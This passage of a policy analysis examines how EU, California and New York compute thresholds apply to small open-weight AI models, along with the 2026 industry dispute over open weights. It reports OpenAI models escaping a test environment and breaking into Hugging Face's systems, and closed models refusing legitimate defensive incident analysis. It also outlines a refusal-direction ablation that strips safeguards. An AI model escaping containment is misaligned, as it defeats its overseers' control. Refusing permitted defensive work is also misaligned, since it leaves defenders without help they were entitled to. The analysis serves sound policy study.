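| California, SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | 2.7% of the threshold | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ | 2.7% of the threshold | No, from 1 January 2027 |

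The example model would need about 56 trillion tokens to reach the EU's higher threshold and 556 trillion to reach the American ones. The Commission mentions a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, so 56 trillion is conceivable, but 556 trillion is far outside the usual range.

The Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware, which multiply processor time by the processor's top speed and the share of that speed in use. In one example, the Commission assumes a top speed for an H100 processor and 50% utilisation. With those values, the 2.1 million processor-hours for gpt-oss-120b come to about $3.7\times10^{24}$ operations. The smaller gpt-oss model took slightly more than a tenth as much. On this estimate, both count as general-purpose models in the EU. Both also fall below every higher threshold, unless OpenAI used a great deal of computing to generate training data.

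A very large mixture-of-experts model can stay below the American thresholds because it uses only its active parameters for each token. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active. A model with 42 billion active parameters would have to train on about 400 trillion tokens to pass $10^{26}$ operations, although reinforcement learning could add a lot of computing. The total parameter count therefore isn't enough to determine whether California's law covers Muse Spark Open.

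### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act normally requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the model counts as open source under the Act, the provider needs only the copyright policy and the training data summary.

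The technical documentation has to describe how the provider tested the model and what it found, though none of these duties is itself a safety test. The exemption therefore removes the only duty that would give regulators the test results for a small open model. Google published few details about its tests of Gemma 4, and if the model qualifies for the exemption, these rules don't require Google to keep a record of the tests and their results for regulators either.

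The Act defines open source more loosely than the Open Source Initiative does. The provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, but not the training data or code. According to the European Commission, the licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model free of charge, though it may include proportionate restrictions to protect public safety. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or requires users above a certain scale to get a separate agreement.

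Apache 2.0, which covers gpt-oss and Gemma 4, should meet the exemption's licensing requirement. The Muse Spark Open licence probably doesn't, because it sets a $20 million threshold for companies that sell access. Google's terms for earlier Gemma models may not have met it either, since Google reserved the right to restrict use. Its switch to Apache 2.0 made the exemption easier to claim, though that may not be why Google switched.

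A model loses the exemption if it carries systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training it took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model is weaker than the most advanced ones, but not by pointing to safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way of managing the risk.

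The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This is its most direct way to reach a small open model, but the standard rises as the best models improve. A small model that matches the flagships of a year earlier might therefore avoid designation, even if those abilities are no less dangerous than they were then. The Commission might have a stronger case for designating a small model with very many users, since it can consider impact as well as ability.

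Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to recall a model, though a recall wouldn't affect copies of open weights that people already have.

These details come from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on how it intends to apply the Act. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

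### How the EU treats a model derived from a flagship

A developer that distils a small model from a flagship must count the computing used to generate any private training data, including data it discarded, but not the computing used to train the flagship. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, compared with about six for training on it.

Suppose a flagship with 200 billion active parameters wrote 5 trillion of the example model's 15 trillion training tokens. That adds

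$$2\times(200\times10^{9})\times(5\times10^{12})=2\times10^{24}$$

operations, for a total of $4.7\times10^{24}$. If the developer kept only a fifth of what the flagship wrote, the addition is five times as large and the total is $1.27\times10^{25}$. The small model is then above the threshold for systemic risk, although it has no more parameters than before.

The rule is stricter if the developer builds the small model from the flagship's own weights, for example by deleting some layers and training the rest further, because the guidelines count the computing used to produce the reused weights. Two developers could therefore have different duties for equally capable small models, depending on how they built them.

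A provider of a model with systemic risk can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The code lets the provider do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025, or have passed a full risk assessment that the provider reported to the Commission's AI Office. The provider must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think it unsafe.

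The new model has to meet three conditions. It must not raise a materially different danger, its scores on quick tests must be no higher than the reference model's apart from negligible differences, and nothing else about it may materially increase the risk. If it meets them, the provider can release it without outside evaluators and needn't give them access afterwards or publish a summary of its safety report. The provider must still assess the model and report to the AI Office.

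A weaker model with open weights shouldn't qualify automatically, because it may lack safeguards that run on the flagship's servers. Samwald and colleagues list a model's release method, and how easily attackers can remove its safeguards, among the sources of risk a provider must consider. Meta's decision to give Muse Glimmer some of the closed Muse Spark's ratings would need closer scrutiny under these conditions.

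The problem with marginal risk also arises under the code. A provider may disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk, and a model that completes the full process can become the reference for the next one, so several small increases could add up. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped, which would be too late for an open model that has already been released.

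For models that get the full assessment, the code requires testers to be as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the likely attackers, and safeguards to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. For an open model, this comes close to requiring a worst-case fine-tuning test. The code also considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations, which would rule out the few days that testers reportedly had for o3. The same timing applies to rivals that sign the code.

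But none of this is required for the example model. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Their developers must publish a report before or at release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A breach can cost them up to $1 million.

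California does not exempt open models. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing the weights of a covered model triggers the same duties as selling access to it.

A small model distilled from a covered flagship is not covered unless the computing power used to train it passes the threshold. The law adds the computing power used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to that of the original model, but it doesn't mention distillation. A model trained from scratch on a flagship's answers is hard to describe as a changed version of the flagship. The case is less clear for a small model made from part of the flagship's weights, because that could qualify as a material change, and the flagship's computing power would then count too.

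The legislators knew about this gap. They wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but they wrote that models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might need further legislation. For now, the law only encourages developers to report serious incidents with models below the threshold. A state department must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions, but its task is to keep them focused on the frontier, so the review is unlikely to extend the law to small models.

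The law's whistleblower protection does extend to smaller models, since it applies to catastrophic risks from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes. Suppose an employee who assesses such risks at a company whose flagship model the law covers finds that a planned small open model could help people build a biological weapon. The company may not punish the employee for reporting this to the authorities, although the law does not require it to publish a risk assessment of the small model.

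The law also limits one use of the marginal-risk argument. A developer may disregard dangerous information that the public can already find in a similar form, but only if the source isn't an AI model. A developer of a covered model couldn't dismiss a danger on the grounds that DeepSeek's model gives the same answer.

New York's RAISE Act was at first broader. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million of computing. It also covered models made from them by distillation, which A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. If Muse Spark was above the thresholds, Muse Glimmer might have been covered too, although lawyers could have disputed whether such a weaker model has "similar"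 capabilities.

New York's rule covering distilled models never took effect. On 27 March 2026, Governor Hochul signed amendments that brought the law close to California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. The amendments removed distilled models from the definition of a frontier model. They also dropped a yearly outside audit and a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have been the closest thing in either state to an absolute threshold, and together with the distillation rule it could have stopped the release of a dangerous small model.

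The definitions in the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, which take effect on 1 January 2027, now use the same computing threshold as California's. A distilled model is therefore covered only if its own training passes $10^{26}$ operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter than California's law in other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. But these rules also apply only to covered models.

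Both states fine large developers that break their own safety frameworks. If a company promised in its framework to test small open models too, the state might be able to enforce that otherwise voluntary promise. It is uncertain whether a court would agree, because the laws require frameworks only for frontier models. The risk of enforcement gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep small models out of the framework.

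### Federal reviews and the debate over a ban

The US government reviewed some flagship AI models in 2026 before the public could use them. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, calls GPT-5.6 the first American frontier model cleared for release through a federal review. The model's strengths in coding, biology and cybersecurity drew the government's attention. The Commerce Department's CAISI ran the review, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part. Sam Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during the talks.

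No federal review seems to cover smaller open models as a class. GPT-5.6 is a closed family of models, and GLM-5.2, which CAISI did test, is a large Chinese model whose release was not conditional on the test. In August, Mark Zuckerberg was still proposing that labs share early versions of their models with the government, which suggests that no general requirement existed. A company may have arranged a private review of a small model, but no public rule appears to require one.

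Reviewing flagship models first is sensible, but their developers can still correct them after release. A short review of a small open model would need fewer people and could prevent a mistake that nobody can correct once the model is released.

The debate over restricting open weights grew in July 2026, the month Moonshot released Kimi K3, and was mostly about Chinese models and distillation. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones and that he would look into them in the coming weeks. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his agency viewed Chinese distillation as intellectual property theft. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warned that large companies could use safety rules to keep out competitors.

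Bessent's demand was hard to apply because American models had no detailed federal safety standards either. Greer's approach could have applied more widely than a rule about China. Supporters of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could in effect restrict open models whose developers had worked independently. A developer would have to prove that its training data contained no answers from a rival's model, which is hard because people post such answers all over the internet. A company that distils its own flagship model, as Meta did for Muse Glimmer, wouldn't have this problem.

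The US government did not ban open weights. Only Mozilla's September report describes this as a decision, in a line saying that Washington "debated a ban and declined it". The line doesn't name any officials or specify whether the ban would have covered all open models or only Chinese ones. There appears to be no public order or statement recording the decision, so officials may have discussed restrictions and then done nothing. Mozilla's campaigning for open source is another reason to treat its account with caution, but the account is consistent with the continued release of open models by American and Chinese companies.

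Congress could still override state AI laws, and according to Cooley, the White House was urging it to do so in March 2026. An override would change little for small open models, because the state laws hardly cover them.

### Whether thresholds encourage releases just below them

The EU gives developers of open models a clear reason to keep training compute below $10^{25}$ operations. At $9\times10^{24}$, a developer with a suitable licence needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. At $1.1\times10^{25}$, it loses its exemption from the documentation requirements and must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Crossing the threshold adds fewer duties for a developer of a closed model, which already has to keep the documentation. In California and New York, developers of open and closed models have the same incentive to stay below the state's threshold. That incentive matters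 less for small models, which are far below the threshold.

The rules also encourage distillation, in which a developer improves a small model by training it on a stronger flagship's answers. The computing used to train the flagship doesn't count toward the small model's threshold, so the developer can stay below the threshold while giving up less ability than it would by stopping training early.

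There seems to be no evidence that any company has designed or openly released a model to stay just below a threshold. The estimated training compute of gpt-oss-120b is well below the EU's higher threshold, at 37% of it. Companies also have better reasons to keep open models small, such as fitting them on one graphics card and protecting sales of their flagship models. Google was already keeping its Gemma models small before any of these laws applied.

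The lack of evidence that developers keep training just below $10^{25}$ operations because of the law is only weak evidence that they don't, since the practice would be hard to detect. Developers often don't publish how much computation they used in training, and the Commission allows estimates to be off by 30%. A developer could honestly estimate $9.3\times10^{24}$ operations for a model that took $1.2\times10^{25}$. A researcher would need reliable figures for many open models to check whether they cluster just below $10^{25}$, or company records showing that someone changed a training plan because of the law.

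A larger weakness is that small models can become dangerous without anybody trying to avoid the rules. If the usual lag holds, a model that fits on one gaming card could match Astra's general abilities during 2027. It might need no more computing than the example model, in which case none of these three laws would require a safety test. The Commission can change its threshold or add ability tests to it. New York's original rule on distilled models would also have helped, but only where regulators could show which larger model the small one was distilled from. Testing directly for dangerous abilities before any widely used open release would cover more cases, though somebody would have to pay for the tests and decide which small developers to exempt.

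## How observers describe these releases and what the evidence shows

Observers variously say that open models are a danger nobody can withdraw after release, that they help defenders, that they are the target of self-serving safety rules, that they are open in name only, or that they slow investment. Most of these descriptions appeared within two weeks in July 2026, when a strong Chinese model set off a dispute among American AI companies. The dispute was mainly about the largest open models, so its arguments apply only partly to a model like Gemma 4 12B.

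### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in mid-July and promised to publish its weights at the end of the month. On 17 July Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had recently hired as "Head of Strategic Futures", wrote a long post about it on X. Dellinger (2026), in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*, quotes him calling open-weight models "effectively ungovernable". That weekend David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, replied that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

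According to a timeline by the trade news site PPC Land, Axios reported on 20 July that the administration had discussed putting Chinese labs on a trade blacklist and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who feared slowing innovation had stopped these plans, but some of them had since left.

Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were also warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models that month. OpenAI's position was milder. Its spokesperson said Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" and asked for a national framework for evaluating new models quickly, but didn't explain how it would work.

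Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, published a letter on 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open weights let businesses use cheap, specialised models for everyday work and pay for frontier models only when they need them. They also expect open weights to increase competition and reduce dependence on a single supplier. They ask the government to give startups more access to computing, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

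OpenAI signed the letter within two days, before Google, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Google had signed by Monday. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a copy of the letter with a later list of names, lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, not including Anthropic.

Anthropic's absence led to accusations that it was using safety to protect its business, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The same day, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that develops open tools for computer security. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*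 reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not join.

| Company | How it earns money | Letter | Founding member of the alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Signed on the first day | Yes |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud services | Signed on the first day | Yes |
| Meta | Advertising | Signed on the first day | No |
| Google | Advertising, cloud services, closed models | Signed within days | No |
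| OpenAI | Closed models | Signed within days | No |
| Anthropic | Closed models | Did not sign | No |

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open-weight models. Nvidia fits this pattern best, because it sells more chips when more people use AI, as Shepard (2026) notes. OpenAI and Google fit less well, since both sell closed models and still signed the letter supporting open weights. But signing required little of them, because both already gave away smaller models and the letter includes no request for companies to open their flagship models.

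Nvidia would profit from open models whether or not they are safe, so its income doesn't show whether its arguments are right. A company's statements deserve more weight when they go against its interest. For example, Amodei acknowledges that a ban would shield American labs from competition, and the letter's signatories admit that nobody can control weights after release.

### A danger that nobody can recall

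Amodei thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones because developers lose control of them after release. He worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that act against their users' intentions. In his strongest example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years at best.

He uses the phrase "a public good" for open models without dangerous capabilities, not for small models in general. He wants mandatory testing only for "sufficiently capable" models, open or closed, and speaks favourably of proposals that would exempt less capable models entirely. He doesn't say where the line should be. Muse Glimmer would probably be below it today, but a model of the same size that matched Astra might not be.

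Ball was also writing about a very strong model. He said he "might be fine" with open weights for models with Kimi K3's level of marginal risk, but was surprised that the Chinese government allowed it. His word "ungovernable" also applies to Gemma, since no government can make everyone delete their copy, but a model can be ungovernable and still do little harm.

Nobody in the dispute seems to deny that an open release is permanent. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous abilities. The letter's signatories reply that closed models aren't safe either, because attackers can steal or misuse them and outsiders can't see when they fail.

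An event earlier that month supports this reply. During a test, OpenAI's models escaped from their closed environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI had not published these models' weights, so the break-in was a poor test of Amodei's argument about open weights, although Axios presented it as a live test. The models did the damage while still under OpenAI's control, but OpenAI could at least stop them afterwards.

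Because an open release is permanent, a small model can do more harm than its abilities suggest. Suppose a flaw in a hosted flagship causes 10 units of harm a month and the developer fixes it after one month, for a total of 10 units. If a similar flaw in a small open model causes 1 unit a month and people use the copies for two years, the total is 24 units.

The comparison changes if another developer publishes a model that is at least as useful to attackers and has the same weakness three months later, because the first release then adds only 3 units of harm. The danger from a small open model thus depends a lot on how soon others match it, which its developer can't know in advance.

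### Which models attackers use

The best official evidence of harm comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In November 2026 it published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attacks by AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen such attacks increase since September. The attackers were using programs that security professionals had written to test their own defences. They combined these with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models.

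This confirms that attackers use open models, but the agency didn't name the models or say how many attacks involved them. It also found that the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave attackers no new abilities, and that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw.

Other accounts do name models. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the AI tools on one attacker's exposed server. The attacker used DeepSeek and had set up another tool to work with GLM-5, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax, all from Chinese developers. The server also had access to the closed models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus through intermediaries.

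The attacker used these Chinese models through online services rather than on private hardware, so DeepSeek could have cut off the access it provided, just as OpenAI can close an account. The attacker may have valued the models for their price or loose safeguards, but it made no difference here that open weights can't be recalled.

OODA Loop, a news digest, summarises research by the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which found that state-linked Chinese groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI. DeepSeek's models are popular with hackers in China because they perform well and are easy to customise, though TeamT5 couldn't always identify which model hackers had used. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with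 attacks. Forum talk is weaker evidence than a recovered server, but it fits the other accounts.

The open models in these accounts are all Chinese, and most are large. Nobody seems to have counted how many attacks involve smaller models from Google, OpenAI or Meta. The share could well be low, because large open models are better at long attacks and cheap to rent. Small models might still help write fraudulent emails or sort stolen files.

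The lack of known cases of misuse proves little, because developers receive no records from models run on private computers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly notes that Anthropic's misuse reports cover only Anthropic's own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being monitored.

A simple calculation shows how many cases investigators would need. Suppose they identify the model in $n$ randomly chosen attacks and never find a smaller model from a frontier lab. The highest share $p$ that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, follows from

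$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

The share could still be as high as 63% with three attacks, but would be at most about 5% with sixty. The public accounts are too few and too far from a random sample to give even a rough estimate. Security companies that recover attackers' servers could help a lot by publishing the names of all the models they find.

### An asset for defenders

In Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the alliance asks governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Its main evidence is how Hugging Face responded to the break-in by OpenAI's models.

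Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder who used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's computers, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several groups of machines over a weekend. The intruder left a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face wanted AI agents to work out the order of events, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

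The analysis required giving the agents large amounts of real attack code. Hugging Face first tried closed models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) later reported that these models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they had refused much of the work. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

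This is good evidence that open models can help defenders, because it comes from a real emergency in which closed models had failed. Hugging Face benefits from the popularity of open models, but it didn't exaggerate the lesson. It wrote that the case was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before they need one.

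This is still a single case, and it involved a large Chinese model. A reader asked under Hugging Face's post whether Qwen3.6-27B, which is about the size of Muse Glimmer, would have been enough. No published test seems to answer that question, though it matters a lot to small companies that can't afford the hardware for GLM-5.2.

Closed developers could solve part of the problem by giving verified defenders models that refuse fewer requests. But a company would need to get approval before an attack, and it would still be sending data about the attack to an outside firm. In a separate article on Anthropic's proposals, the law firm Mishcon de Reya says open models remain important for professional uses including sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing. Smaller models can do some of this work on an ordinary office computer.

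It is much less certain whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. The alliance expects defenders to gain most, because more of them could test and strengthen their systems. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely that attackers will gain most. An earlier NCSC assessment of cyber threats up to 2027 found that capable open models probably make it easier to build tools for both attackers and defenders, but it did not conclude which group benefits more.

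A more recent warning from the same agency supports Amodei's view. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official there, said in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake, but a hospital that lets an agent change its network could shut down its own equipment. Chismon was talking about AI in general, so this doesn't count against open models in particular, but it does mean that defenders may benefit less than attackers even if both have the same access.

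Like Amodei and Ball, the alliance is mostly concerned with the strongest models. It warns against "blanket restrictions on open frontier AI systems", so exempting small models would do little to address its objection.

### Safety research that needs the weights

Smaller open models have a clearer benefit in research. AISI writes that some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to a model's weights. With the weights, researchers can measure and change what happens inside the model. A university can afford to do this with a small model that runs on one processor.

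Andy Arditi and colleagues did so in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They studied 13 open chat models, including two early Gemma models. They compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, and found a single direction $\hat r$ that accounted for its refusals. If $x$ is the list of numbers that represents a word at some point inside the model, they removed this direction by computing

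$$x'=x-(\hat r\cdot x)\,\hat r$$

Removing the direction made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The study taught safety researchers how refusals work and how fragile they are. It also gave attackers a way to remove refusals without further training, so it is evidence of both benefit and harm.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which sorts messages, is a small model that people can use directly for safety. At its release, OpenAI reported that the model applied several policies at once more accurately than GPT-5 Thinking, a much more general closed model. OpenAI also warned that a conventional filter trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples could still do better on complex risks. These are OpenAI's own tests, but even if the model is only about as good as a closed one, it is useful because a small website can run it privately.

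Amodei objects to the letter's claim that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards. He is right that "necessarily" is too strong, since a closed lab can study its own models and apply what it learns to all its users at once. He still sees some promise in making open models safer, and mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separate modules. The better argument for small open models is that they let many more people take part in safety research.

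### Safety rules that protect the largest companies

Sacks believes that the leading labs use safety to get rid of free competitors. The best evidence comes from an unnamed source in an Axios report, which PPC Land summarises. The source said that leading AI labs "or their allies" asked officials roughly two to four times a year to ban open-source models. The claim is serious if true, but the summary names no lab and doesn't specify who the allies are.

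Ball's post also gives Sacks some support. Ball expected the administration to see Chinese models as a threat, and described how it could discourage their use without a ban by warning that they might contain hidden backdoors: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off." Such warnings would discourage use whether or not the backdoors exist, so they would do more to protect sales than security.

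A safety rule can favour large companies even when it is sincerely meant. Kahn (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. If required tests cost $5 million, they would take less than 0.01% of that revenue, but 10% of the revenue of a startup that brings in $50 million a year. Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible, but thinks restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers.

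Amodei replies that he opposes a ban and that the tests he proposes would apply to closed models too. Anthropic has also supported rules that would burden it. According to Axios, the company endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with published findings, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these requirements.

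This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic's safety talk is only a pretext, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a rule that costs a company money can still help it by costing its competitors more. By August, Sacks was saying that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and have a reputation for being slow. Kahn answers that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

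Smaller models complicate the accusation. Under a rule that tested only the most capable models, Google and OpenAI could keep giving away Gemma and gpt-oss, but Moonshot and Z.ai would have to submit their best open models, which compete with the paid flagships, for testing. The rule would help the American labs commercially, but it would also cover the open models most likely to be dangerous, so a lab's support for it doesn't alone show the lab's motive. It would be more useful to check whether Claude and Kimi have to pass the same tests, and whether a developer that passes may then publish its weights.

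Dellinger mentions reports that Sacks holds nearly 500 stakes in companies with ties to AI, and argues that Sacks's real aim is to prevent regulation. Sacks's interests are a reason to check his claims, but they don't change the arithmetic about testing costs.

### Openness in name only

Mozilla has a different kind of complaint. It found that none of sixteen notable open releases meets the open-source definition, and it wants developers to release more. It signed the July letter but still objects to how companies use the word "open".

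Experts made the same criticism of gpt-oss when it came out. Goldman reported that they considered the models "hardly" open, because OpenAI kept its training data and the methods behind its best models secret. OpenAI accurately describes the models as open-weight, but it put "oss", the usual abbreviation for open-source software, in their name.

Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Goldman that releasing only the weights is the best a company can do if it wants to protect its core business and also give the public something useful. Developers who just want to build a product will mostly agree, since they need the weights and a permissive licence much more than the training data.

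The complaint is stronger on safety. The July letter's signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which many people can inspect for flaws, but nobody can read billions of parameters line by line as a programmer reads source code. Outsiders also don't have the training data for gpt-oss, so they can only test how the finished model behaves and can't check whether OpenAI removed as much hazardous biology from the data as it reports.

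Full openness is possible, at least for developers without a flagship model to protect. Mozilla's introduction mentions a Swiss public consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code. So Mozilla's result applies to the releases it examined, not every open model.

The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, wrote in November 2025 that the United States had about as many labs releasing good models as China, but that many American labs had much less impact because they released smaller models under more restrictive licences. Google has since moved Gemma to Apache 2.0, which addresses the criticism about licences but not the one about size.

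### A brake on investment

Ball also argued against open models on economic grounds, calling them "inherently decelerationist" and writing that "in the end, open-weight models deter further AI capex" (spending on data centres and other equipment). If anyone can get a model for free, he reasoned, companies can't earn back what it costs to develop the next one. He expected the state to end up providing AI as a public service, which he called "full AI communism".

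The first part of this argument is ordinary economics. Suppose a new flagship costs $K$ to develop and earns a margin of $m$ per month until a free model matches it after $L$ months. Let $R$ be what it earns after that. The investment pays if

$$mL+R\ge K$$

With invented values of $K=\$2$ billion, $m=\$300$ million and $R=\$500$ million, the company needs a lead of at least five months to break even. With a four-month lead, it would lose $300 million and might not build the model. But if loyal customers raise $R$ to $1 billion, a lead of about three and a half months is enough. So the effect of open models depends on both how quickly they catch up and how quickly customers leave.

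Mozilla reports that the lowest price for a GPT-4-level model fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, halving roughly every seven and a half months. Open releases can't account for all of the decline, because closed companies were also competing with each other and finding cheaper ways to run their models.

Customers don't seem to be leaving closed models in large numbers, though. In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 50% used both open and closed models, 29% only open ones and 21% only closed ones, so about 70% of those who used closed models also used open ones. The survey doesn't show how much they spent on each. Anthropic's expected revenue of $65 billion, reported a month after Kimi K3 appeared, suggests that a closed lab can still earn a great deal. There is no sign yet of the collapse Ball fears, although revenue doesn't measure investment and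 a month is too short to see the effect of one model.

Open models may also shift investment from training AI models to running them, because companies will need more chips if cheap models lead more people to use AI. That is why Nvidia can welcome a development that worries OpenAI. Axios sees a risk to the closed labs either way, since open models could turn AI into a commodity and squeeze their margins, while restrictions could make access more expensive and slow adoption.

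Dellinger thinks Ball is mainly worried about OpenAI's profits. Ball may be, but investors would worry the same way about any company in OpenAI's position. Ball's post is weaker where it claims that Chinese labs publish weights because few people would pay for their models. Lambert sees strong demand for Moonshot's and Z.ai's paid coding plans, which suggests otherwise.

The investment argument is weak for smaller models. The best open model determines how long a flagship model's lead lasts, and that open model is usually large and Chinese. Gemma 4 12B doesn't shorten the lead if Kimi K3 is already available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in August 2025 that the company viewed gpt-oss as "complementary" to its other products.
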